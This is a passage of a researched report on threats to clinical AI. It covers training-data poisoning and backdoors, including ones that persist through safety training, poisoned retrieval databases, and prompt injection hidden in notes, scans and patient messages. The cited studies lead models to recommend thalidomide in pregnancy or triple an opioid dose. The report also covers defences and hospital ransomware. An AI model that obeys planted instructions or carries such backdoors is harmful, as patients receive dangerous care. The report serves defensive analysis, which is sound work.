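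A model can easily learn a trigger phrase because nothing else in its training data contradicts it, whereas a false claim about vaccines is contradicted by a great deal of accurate text. The success of such a claim may therefore depend on what share of the text on its topic is poisoned, which would make rare subjects easier to corrupt. In The Pile, the names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms, while strokes and blood pressure are among the most common. Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis directly.

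General damage follows yet another rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss grew roughly as

loss of quality ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the share of corrupted text, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to corrupt more text as the training set grows, and developers would notice the drop in quality.

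It is less clear how well poison survives fine-tuning on clean data, and two studies disagree on the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, including Pfizer over Moderna. The models showed the preference when this text made up 0.001% of tokens. After fine-tuning, the smallest models kept about 40% of the effect and the largest, with around a billion weights, kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor, using a poison share of 0.1%. After fine-tuning, their model with 4 billion weights carried out the planted action at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

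The two results may be compatible. Fine-tuning on clean data trains a model to give balanced answers, which could remove a bias. But clean data contains no examples of the trigger, so it does not train the model to stop responding to it. Both teams worked with small models, however, and the behaviours differ in too many ways to be sure of this explanation.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

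A hospital might test a batch of training data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone and looking for odd behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed how this test can fail. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a model instructed to answer in German had written for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the user was called Michael, and never for anyone else.

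They explain this with a regression model, which a simplified version can illustrate. Let a be the weight the model gives to the task (writing lists) and b the weight it gives to the trigger (the name), and suppose the task is three times as prominent in the input. The poisoned examples require

3a + b = 1,

where 1 means that the model has learned the behaviour. Training favours small weights, and the smallest pair that satisfies the equation is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. When the name appears in an unrelated question, only b counts, so the behaviour barely shows. Clean examples of the same task without the name add a second equation, 3a = 0. Now a must be 0 and b must be 1, which makes the trigger ten times stronger.

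The effect also appeared in an image classifier, so it is not specific to language models. It requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and a trigger that the clean data lacks. Hospital fine-tuning could easily meet the second condition. If one clinic's notes contain the trigger and the other clinics' notes are clean, training on the mixture is more dangerous than training on that one clinic's notes alone. Developers therefore also have to test the model trained on the final mixture.

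### Records, scans and shared training

Poisoned records could corrupt hospital models that make predictions rather than write text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors in four clinical language models that predict from a patient's notes whether the patient will die in hospital. The researchers fine-tuned the models on MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records. A wrong prediction could lower a very ill patient's priority for care.

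In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are typically enough to compromise a model, including models that read scans as well as language models. Many of the experiments used standard collections of everyday photographs, so the range is only a rough guide for medicine. In a training set of a million scans, 250 poisoned images would be 0.025% of the total.

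The same review describes eight hypothetical attack scenarios. In one, hospitals train a shared model through federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. This protects patient privacy, but nobody outside a hospital can inspect the records it trained on, so one compromised hospital could affect the model that all of them use.

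### Poisoned retrieval databases

Corrupting a retrieval database takes far fewer documents than poisoning training data. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites an earlier experiment in which five planted texts per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. The attacker knew the question in advance. Most attacks on medical databases have also assumed this knowledge, according to *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studies attackers who do not know the question. The assumption is fairly realistic in medicine, because anyone can guess that doctors will ask about the dose of a common antibiotic.

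Attackers can also poison the databases of scans and reports that medical models consult when answering questions. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, planted false entries in a database used by a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. On one set of X-rays, the model's score fell from 58.0 to 53.7 with false reports, and to 47.1 with a mixture of false images and reports. False images alone did not lower it. The team assumed that outsiders can contribute entries through routine updates. A hospital whose staff choose every document would be harder to attack, unless an insider helped or a publisher it trusted had been compromised. Planted text can also carry hidden instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection.

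One possible defence is to decide case by case whether to rely on a retrieved passage. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests this with planted passages such as outdated guidelines and reversed warnings about who should not take a drug. In its system, a judge rates the passage before the system commits to an answer based on it. But a genuine new guideline can also contradict what the model learned earlier. If the judge rejected too many of these guidelines, the system would keep recommending outdated treatments, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a database.

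Poisoning is easier to trace and fix in a database than in a model. A system that draws on a database can show the doctor which passage it used, and staff can delete a false passage in minutes. A poisoned model has no such passage to show, and removing the false claim may require retraining the model.

### Who would do it, and who would notice

The people best placed to poison a hospital's own data are those who already handle it, such as radiology technicians, data analysts and staff who document patient visits. Abtahi and colleagues assume their attackers have only this routine access. An outside intruder could do the same if they stayed in the network until the next round of training. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) found that hacking groups stayed an average of 517 days in five long-running campaigns, though five is a small sample and the campaigns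 were not aimed at AI.

The case that attackers will poison medical training data is weaker on motive. Someone who posts false articles on the web cannot choose which model will learn from them, or when, so the method is useless for harming a particular patient or extorting money quickly. It suits people who want to spread a claim widely, such as opponents of vaccination or a company promoting its drug. Many of them already publish their claims for human readers, and models may learn from those pages without anyone intending it. No hospital appears to have reported a deliberate poisoning of its language model. Rahi and colleagues note that threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

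A hospital could easily miss a poisoning attack. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an assistant that answers 20,000 questions a month, 50 of them about one drug, and normally gets 4% of its answers wrong. If poisoning raises the error rate for that drug to 10%, errors about the drug rise from an average of two a month to five, and total errors rise from 800 to 803. Even someone tracking that drug might not suspect an attack, because five or more errors would occur by chance in about one month in 20 without poisoning.

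The difference becomes clear over a year, with about 60 errors instead of 24. But the hospital would see it only if staff recognised each wrong answer and recorded errors by drug. Most of the errors would do no visible harm, because a doctor would correct them or the patient would recover anyway. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning. This is expert judgement, since there are no real cases to measure.

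A hospital that found a pattern of bad advice would still not know its cause. A model may give bad advice about a drug because many web pages about it are outdated, because the supplier changed something in an update, or because the hospital's own notes reflect an old habit. If the model does worse for one group of patients, investigators may attribute this to the inequalities that medical data often reflect. Abtahi and colleagues add that privacy law makes hospitals reluctant to compare records across patients and institutions, as an investigation would require. The hospital also cannot search a commercial model's training data for a false article if the supplier keeps that data secret.

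### Checking sources and files

Provenance records show where training data came from and who changed it. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers who fine-tune a model on patient notes document which computer systems the notes came from and what period they cover. They compare this to drug makers' duty to disclose where their ingredients come from. Such records would let investigators find and remove the notes from one clinic and retrain the model, but they would not stop an insider from writing a false note.

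Using only trusted sources would remove the easiest way to poison a model. A model trained on PubMed and official guidelines would not learn from web comments, but it would also see much less of the ordinary language that helps it understand how patients describe their symptoms. Developers could compromise by keeping web text for general language and filtering out its medical claims, although a filter that removed most of them would also remove many good explanations written for patients. Even a moderated source carries some risk. Alber and colleagues count Wikipedia as safe because volunteers correct it, but note that a false edit timed to coincide with a download could end up in the training data.

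Downloaded weights need a different check, using a checksum, which is a hash of the model file like the one that protects a signed scan. If the developer publishes the checksum, the hospital can confirm that nobody altered the file during the download. This costs almost nothing, and every hospital should do it.

A matching checksum shows only that the hospital has the file the publisher released. The checksum will also match if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data or is the attacker. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes how researchers altered an open model to spread misinformation and posted it on Hugging Face to show that people might download it unknowingly. The hospital therefore has to get the checksum from a developer it has reason to trust, not from the page that offers the file. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hospital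 also needs to record a new checksum for its own version.

Safety training by the hospital cannot replace these checks. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors persisted through the main safety training methods.

### Testing answers

Goh and colleagues suggest testing a model on cases like those the hospital sees, such as emergency patients with the department's usual mix of complaints, and on problems that require several steps of reasoning. Staff should write these cases themselves and keep them out of the training data. Such tests are closer to real use than exam questions, but they can reveal a backdoor only if a case contains the trigger, the same limitation as in the drone-landing experiment.

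False beliefs without a trigger are hard to find because there are so many topics to test. Testing 2,000 drugs with 50 questions each means checking 100,000 answers. With the error rates from the earlier example, the model would make about five errors on a drug targeted by the poisoning, but by chance it would make as many on about 100 of the unaffected drugs. It is more realistic to test a short list of drugs for which a mistake can kill, with several hundred questions each, and to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

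Alber and colleagues proposed checking every answer a model gives. Their program uses GPT-4 to break an answer into statements that each link two medical terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. It then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such links extracted from PubMed, and flags the answer if it finds no match. The program caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and about four fifths of the passages it flagged were harmful, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

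Those results depend on how many of the test passages were harmful. If half were harmful, the program wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a hospital where one answer in 100 is harmful, fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct, and doctors would soon ignore the flags. The program could still be useful for choosing which answers to review each week, because it would reduce the number to read by more than three quarters and miss few of the harmful ones.

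The graph also contains almost no negative statements, so it is hard to verify a correct answer that a drug does not treat a disease. It cannot be used to confirm treatments approved after it was built. With a different medical database, the team could verify only about 11% of true statements.

Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoning by comparing the answers of several models, though they have not tested this. It should work well against a poisoned hospital data set, which affects one model. It is weaker against poisoned web text, because models from different companies may have been trained on the same pages and could then give the same wrong answer, a common-mode failure. Hospital prescribing software that rejects doses above a fixed maximum does not learn from the web, so it would stop a tenfold overdose even if the model's training data were poisoned. It would not stop a plausible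 recommendation of the wrong drug.

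## Hidden instructions to clinical assistants

Prompt injection is more direct than poisoning a language model's training data, which takes patience because the attacker cannot choose which model will be trained on the data. If a hospital's AI assistant reads a referral letter that contains an instruction addressed to it, the assistant may follow the instruction, and the doctor who asked for a summary may never see it.

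### Why a model may follow what it reads

The hospital's software typically joins the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's request and the patient's documents into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give more weight to some parts than others, but the software doesn't enforce this. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps commands and data apart, so it never runs a patient's surname as a command.

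A model cannot ignore every instruction in a clinical document, because many of them are legitimate. For example, a discharge letter that asks for a repeat potassium test in a week should affect the model's summary. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. Someone who writes a web page may decide what it contains, but has no right to change the task of a person who consults it. The model has to infer this difference from the text alone.

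Goh and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the user types the instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is in material the model reads. An indirect attacker only needs to place text where the model will find it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The text can be too faint or too small for a person to notice.

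Injected text can change an assistant's recommendation without giving an order. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) describes a system that correctly recommended a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV. The researchers then added one note that cited an expert consensus and read like something a colleague might have written, and the system recommended reassuring the parents instead.

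### Drafting text and taking action

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the surrounding software allows the model to do. Many clinical assistants only draft text, so a false statement has to get past a reader before it affects a patient. An agent is a model that can act by calling other programs. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, uses a simulated record system in which they can read laboratory results and notes, and create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. An agent with this access could turn an instruction hidden in a note into an order without anyone retyping it.

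An agent that reads outside documents, can open any patient's record and can send messages could also follow a hidden instruction to send those records to the attacker. An assistant that can see only one patient's record can reveal little about anyone else.

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a public medical chatbot and a separate system that renews prescriptions in a pilot scheme in Utah. The security firm Mindgard used fake regulatory updates to get the chatbot to triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the Utah system is built differently and cannot change a dose. A researcher might convince the chatbot to say it will change a dose, he said, "but it's not actually doing it".

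Pavelle's distinction is sound but limited, and Mindgard conceded that it could not tell whether the Utah system shared the flaws. But an attack can also alter a draft. SC Media reported that the testers also got the tripled dose into a clinical note, which the system could then send to a doctor for approval.

### Instructions hidden in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested 594 attacks on four models that read both images and text. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers and included liver scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of skin. The researchers asked each model to describe an image, then repeated the request with an added instruction to report the organ as healthy. They placed the instruction in the request, in the image or in the preceding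 image.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These were general-purpose models, and even without an attack they missed many cancers that a specialist would see at once. The miss rates are therefore a poor guide to how approved diagnostic software would perform. The important result is that every model missed more cancers when attacked.

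A radiologist would notice large white lettering across a scan, so the results for hidden text matter more. Faint or tiny text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was less effective on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate was 33% with faint text and 58% with conspicuous text. Unlike attacks that remove a tumour from a scan, all these attacks left the cancer visible, so a doctor who looked at the image could still find it.

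### Thalidomide in pregnancy

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each three times per model with an attack and three times without, which gave 216 conversations. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden text to the patient's third message. Some of that text cited invented guidelines or studies.

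The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

The worst cases included recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so in all six attempts, while Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times. All three models recommended the opioid meperidine every time to a patient taking an antidepressant that can interact fatally with it. The paper gives an attack success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous group of scenarios, but its list of scenarios and refusals implies 93.3%. It seems to have swapped the figures for its two groups.

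The team then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. Five attempts per model is a small sample, but none of the models recommended thalidomide without the attack.

This experiment is weaker evidence about referral letters and web pages than the rates suggest. The hidden text was part of the patient's own message, which a model has good reason to trust. The experiment also assumes an attacker who controls code in the patient's browser, and someone with that access could rewrite any model's answer on the screen, however well the model was trained.

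### Do the older rates still hold?

Tests published in 2026 confirm the weakness, but not a rate as high as 94% for every system. Sakib and colleagues added a single passage to the records in 591 exam-style cases, using eight kinds of attack, and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Used as single models, Qwen3.8-27B changed its answer in 28.7% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 52.2%.

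They also tested systems in which several copies of a model discuss a case, like a panel of specialists. The attack succeeded in 21.7% to 60.9% of cases, so discussion did not reliably help. Every copy reads the same poisoned record, which makes this another common-mode failure. In one system, most copies agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of the clean records and nearly two thirds of the attacked ones.

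These rates are lower than those in the 2025 consultation study, but they do not show that models have improved, because the two teams used different models, put the text in different places and counted success differently. Multiple-choice questions also miss the ways a free-text answer can be partly wrong. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tried to measure clinical harm directly by having a second model rate each answer's severity. The team counted the 27% of attacked cases with unusable ratings as unsafe, so its totals probably overstate the harm.

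Surgical assistants are also vulnerable. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 video clips, with questions such as whether there was bleeding or a needle in view. False text in the request cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, from 80% to 45%. When a false message was disguised as device information on the video, Gemini's recognition of bleeding fell from 100% to 93%, and GPT-o4-mini-high's fell from 80% to 50%.

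Subtler attacks also work on ordinary notes. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York added one fake recommendation to real discharge summaries, and several of the nine models they tested treated it as genuine, according to *Healthcare AI repeats lies* in Becker's Hospital Review.

No clinical test of the newest commercial models seems to have been published. There is even less evidence about agents that place orders. Only three of the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench, a common test of such agents, require a medication order. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) added 15 more, on replacing potassium and magnesium. Outside medicine, the April 2026 survey of agent security cites success rates of 50% to 80% for attacks on coding agents in commercial use. A hospital should therefore assume that a persistent attacker will sometimes succeed.

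### Who would plant an instruction

A patient who wants a drug can talk to the assistant directly. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported concern that people with addictions might manipulate the renewal system, although the system excludes commonly abused painkillers. Such a patient may not need a prompt injection, because lying about symptoms can work on the assistant as it does on human doctors. A prompt injection is useful when the software checks the patient's answers against other information and the patient wants it to skip that check.

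A person claiming disability benefits has a better opportunity to hide instructions, because the insurer asks the claimant to submit documents. If a model summarises them for whoever decides the claim, the claimant could include a hidden sentence telling it to stress the severity of the injury. Medical publishing has the same weakness, because an author could hide praise in a manuscript in case a reviewer gives it to a language model. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* tested three commercial models in simulated reviews of manuscripts containing such text. In both cases the attacker can submit the document legitimately, without breaking into a system.

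Someone selling a supplement could hide recommendations for it on ordinary web pages, without targeting anyone in particular, and profit if a few assistants repeat them to patients. In the consultation study, all 45 attempts to make a model recommend red ginseng succeeded, perhaps because there is some weak evidence for it and the advice sounds harmless. The advice was unsafe in two of the scenarios, where the patients had cancer or were bleeding.

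Clusmann and colleagues also list blackmailers, malicious insiders and hostile states as possible attackers. An intruder who can edit a patient's record could simply invent an allergy or change a dose, which would mislead doctors as well as software. Hidden instructions are more attractive to an intruder who can add a document but not open the rest of the system, because an AI agent may have the access the intruder lacks. Such documents can come from outside the hospital, as when imaging centres send scans on discs.

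Prompt injection does not appear to have caused any confirmed injury or wrong prescription in a clinic. Mindgard's work was a test, and the hospital studies were simulations. Hidden instructions occur elsewhere, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies how common they are. As with poisoning, a hospital could mistake an attack for an ordinary error.

### Why filtering is not enough

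Developers have tried to separate trusted from untrusted text in the prompt by putting delimiters around the patient's record or warning the model not to follow instructions in it. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, delimiters did not help any model. A warning reduced the attack success rate from 28.7% to 20.1% with Qwen and barely changed it with Llama. Llama resisted attacks little better after training to follow only trusted instructions, and its accuracy on clean cases fell from 83.2% to 76.5%.

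Filters are meant to find injected text and remove it or block the record. With the best filter tested, attacks still succeeded between 9.9% and 23.9% of the time, depending on the system. Existing defences could stop attacks that gave the model explicit orders. But the filters looked for commands, and a note attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists contained none. It still succeeded in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with the other, even against whichever existing defence worked best on it.

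A stricter filter would catch more of these notes, but it would also delete real advice from specialists. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, at least one in ten attempts will get through about 65% of the time.

Checking whether the patient's findings support a claim works better than looking for suspicious wording. Sakib and colleagues built a defence that separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. It checks each judgement against the findings, deletes any that they don't support and asks the system to decide again. This reduced the attacks' success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean cases. The defence was less effective on the free-text cases from *MPIB*, where it roughly halved the share of harmful answers, to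 between 12.4% and 19.9%.

The defence works because the same model that had followed an injected passage usually rejected it when asked to judge it separately. But the defence uses the findings as evidence, so an attacker can mislead the checker by inventing a plausible test result instead of an opinion. The hospital can prevent some of this by taking test results directly from the laboratory system rather than from the text of a letter.

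### Limits on what an assistant may do

Limits outside the model work even if the injection succeeds. Doctronic's Utah system can renew only 190 listed drugs that a doctor has already prescribed. It cannot start a treatment or change a dose, and it checks the state's prescription database. As long as ordinary code enforces these rules, text in a conversation cannot override them. At worst, an attacker obtains another supply of a drug the patient already takes, which can still be harmful if the patient should have stopped.

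The same principle applies to hospital assistants, and the limits should match the job.

| What the assistant can do | What a hidden instruction could cause | Limit that does not depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one patient's record | A missing or false statement | Access to that record only, with links to the original entries |
| Advise patients | Dangerous advice | No access to prescribing, and fixed warnings for high-risk drugs |
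| Renew prescriptions | An unneeded supply | A fixed drug list, no dose changes and a cap on quantity |
| Place orders and send messages | A harmful order or leaked records | Fixed dose maximums, approved recipients and no access to other patients |

Black Book Research's *Black Book Report Warns Hospital AI Adoption Is Outpacing Cybersecurity Controls* (2026), a press release from a market-research firm, recommends that no agent have broader powers than the human role it supports. That is a reasonable minimum, but it probably allows too much. A nurse may be able to open hundreds of records, but will not send them to a stranger because a referral letter says to. An agent that reads outside documents might, so it needs tighter limits than a person in the same job. It should not be able to send messages outside the hospital unless it needs to.

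Limits can also harm patients, because every refill the software refuses goes back to a doctor, and Doctronic's managers point out that people die when they cannot get their medicines in time. This is a good argument for letting software renew routine drugs, but not for letting the same software change doses.

### Approval by a clinician

Requiring a clinician to confirm each consequential action should stop an injected order before it reaches the patient. The Hungarian news site Origo reported in October that doctors still have to approve every prescription renewal Doctronic's system proposes (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, doctors would disagree with about 65 of the 720 renewals proposed per 1,000 requests, even without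 an attack.

A doctor who agrees with nine in ten proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be right, so their attention fades. If the doctor has half an hour to approve 60 proposals, that leaves 30 seconds for each, but opening the record and checking the latest results might take two minutes. In practice the doctor will read the assistant's summary and click to approve. If a hidden instruction has shaped the summary too, as in Mindgard's clinical note, the doctor is checking the proposal against text that the attacker has also influenced.

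A second model that checks the first can fail in the same way. Clusmann and colleagues had a supervisor model search for malicious content and correct the first answer, but the supervisor saw the same image, and this did not significantly help any of the models. Asking for ethical behaviour helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. Safety reminders also partly protected models that received unsafe clinical instructions, reducing harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% in another Mount Sinai study, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*.

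A doctor's approval is a better safeguard when the screen shows evidence the assistant did not write. For a potassium order, ordinary code could display the latest laboratory value, the current dose and the proposed one. It also helps to ask for approval only when an action could injure someone or disclose data, so that the doctor can spend two minutes on each request.

Utah is reducing review as its pilots progress. Nolla Health's app prescribes eight acne creams and gels, and a doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the doctor checks prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out, and from then on samples at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). If five prescriptions in a month were manipulated, a 10% sample would include at least one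 of them about 41% of the time, and the patients would already have the medicine. That seems acceptable when the likely side effects are redness and peeling. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar move to later review for August AI, which will renew long-term medicines. Later review is harder to justify there, since some of those drugs need regular blood tests.

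### Logs that keep the hidden text

*PhysicianBench* records every model response and action, and a hospital's agent should do the same. The log also has to keep the exact text the model received. If it keeps only a link to the referral letter, an investigator may open the letter and see nothing wrong, because the instruction is invisible on the page. With the full text, staff can find the hidden instruction, search for it in other patients' documents and correct any later notes that copied the false statement.

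Logs help only after the event, so they cannot replace limits on doses or orders. They also contain patient records, which makes them worth stealing. The hospital should store them where the agent can add entries but cannot read or delete them, so that a hidden instruction cannot make it erase the evidence.

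## Ransomware and the sudden loss of hospital systems

Criminals regularly endanger patients by making a hospital's computers unusable, whereas nobody is known to have harmed a patient by altering a scan or hiding instructions in a referral letter. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers then offer to sell the key. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. Healthcare organisations sent the FBI 460 ransomware reports in 2025, up from 238 in 2024, according to Dilworth's *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*.

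### London, Mississippi and New Mexico

Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. After a criminal group called Qilin attacked it in June 2024, doctors waited far longer than usual for blood test results, and full recovery took months. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*.

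The harm in London is unusually well documented. According to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, nearly 600 incident reports mentioned the attack, and patients' care suffered in 170 of them, with severe harm in one case and moderate harm in 14. An investigation at King's College Hospital also found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's unexpected death.

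The University of Mississippi Medical Center lost the use of its patient records and phones on 19 February 2026. Its technicians then shut down every other system to check that it was safe, according to *We Press On* (2026) by Lou Ann Woodward, the centre's head. Emergency departments stayed open, but the centre cancelled planned operations and closed its clinics across the state for nine days. After four days, staff restarted chemotherapy in a clinic that ran entirely offline, according to the centre's *This has pulled us together* (2026).

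The University of New Mexico recovered much faster from an attack on 26 October 2026. Staff detected the intrusion at about 11:30 a.m. and were told about 40 minutes later to shut down and unplug their computers (Help Net Security, *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack*, 2026). The state's only top-level trauma centre limited new admissions for two hours, and outpatient surgery and appointments stopped for the rest of the day (UNM Health Sciences Center, 2026). All facilities were fully working two days later, without a ransom payment.

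Neither American hospital appears to have published a count of patients harmed, but the lack of a count is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Nursing managers in Mississippi suspended the routine audits that normally reveal mistakes, so that staff could concentrate on patients.

### Deaths during attacks

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of ransomware attacks to payment records from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. An earlier version of the study (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

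The researchers could not simply compare patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had already gone home. The sickest patients stay longest, so those in hospital on any given day are more likely to die. At similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state that had not been attacked, this gap was 2.77 percentage points. At the attacked hospitals it was 3.95 points. The attack's effect is the difference between the gaps:

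3.95 − 2.77 = 1.18 percentage points.

After adjusting for age, illness and type of admission, Neprash and colleagues estimated the increase in the death rate at 1.27 percentage points, a relative rise of 34% on the average rate of 3.74%. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 points, or 11% to 57% in relative terms. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the relative rise was 38%.

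These figures help explain why single attacks are seldom proven to have caused a death. If 200 such patients are in a hospital when an attack begins, the estimate implies two or three extra deaths, but the number of deaths among 200 patients varies by about that much by chance alone.

The study covers only patients in traditional Medicare, so it provides little evidence about children or younger adults. It cannot show which lost system caused a death, and its death rates exclude people whose clinic appointments never took place. The earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. If that still holds in the final data, the attacks may have brought some deaths forward by days or weeks. The method is still strong because none of the hospital characteristics the researchers measured predicted when an attack would come.

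The study found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which take in diverted patients. An average over all patients could still hide harm to the few who need treatment within minutes.

Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, gathered 316 reported harms, 132 from published studies and the rest from Reddit posts, which are harder to verify. The patients most at risk were those with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury, for whom minutes or hours decide the outcome, and those with conditions such as cancer or diabetes, who depend on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly without them. The reports include fetal deaths after monitoring links failed.

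### Losing a tool and losing the records

When a hospital loses an AI tool, people have to do the tool's work, but they may still have the information they would lack if the hospital had lost its records.

| What fails | What staff lose | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Allergies, past results and current drugs | Ask the patient and start a paper chart |
| Triage tool | The order in which to see patients or read scans | Rank cases themselves |
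| Imaging tool | A second reader | Read scans unaided, if the archive works |
| Documentation tool | Time | Write their own notes and see fewer patients |

Suppose a radiologist has 100 scans to read at six minutes each, and three of them show a bleed that nobody suspected. If software moves those three to the front, the radiologist reads all three within 18 minutes. In random order, each would wait about five hours on average. Doctors can mark a scan as urgent when they order it, but that does not help with a bleed they did not suspect.

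When an attack disables an AI tool, the hospital also has to replace the time the tool saved, which is hard to do at short notice. If a documentation tool saves a doctor five minutes on each of 20 patients, the hospital may already have used those 100 minutes to book more appointments or employ fewer doctors.

Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, simulated attacks on an imaginary hospital network. When they made clinical work depend more on the devices, their index of clinical harm rose from about 1.0 to 7.6, although the attackers compromised no more equipment. The result follows from how they defined the index, but it fairly describes how the same intrusion does more damage in a hospital that relies more on its computers.

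An AI tool can also fail while the hospital's own systems work. In 2021 an attack on a cloud service run by Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, interrupted cancer treatment at several organisations without compromising the treatment machines. A similar attack could make a triage model that runs on a supplier's computers unavailable to many hospitals at once.

Restarting an AI tool after an attack can also be dangerous. A program that predicts which patients will deteriorate relies on recent readings in the electronic record, and after nine days of paper charts those readings are missing. If the program treats missing readings as normal, it may rate a very ill patient as safe. Staff should keep it switched off until they have entered the readings, or at least set it to flag patients with too little data.

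### Skills that fade with use of AI

Staff can take over from a tool only if they still know how to do its job. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

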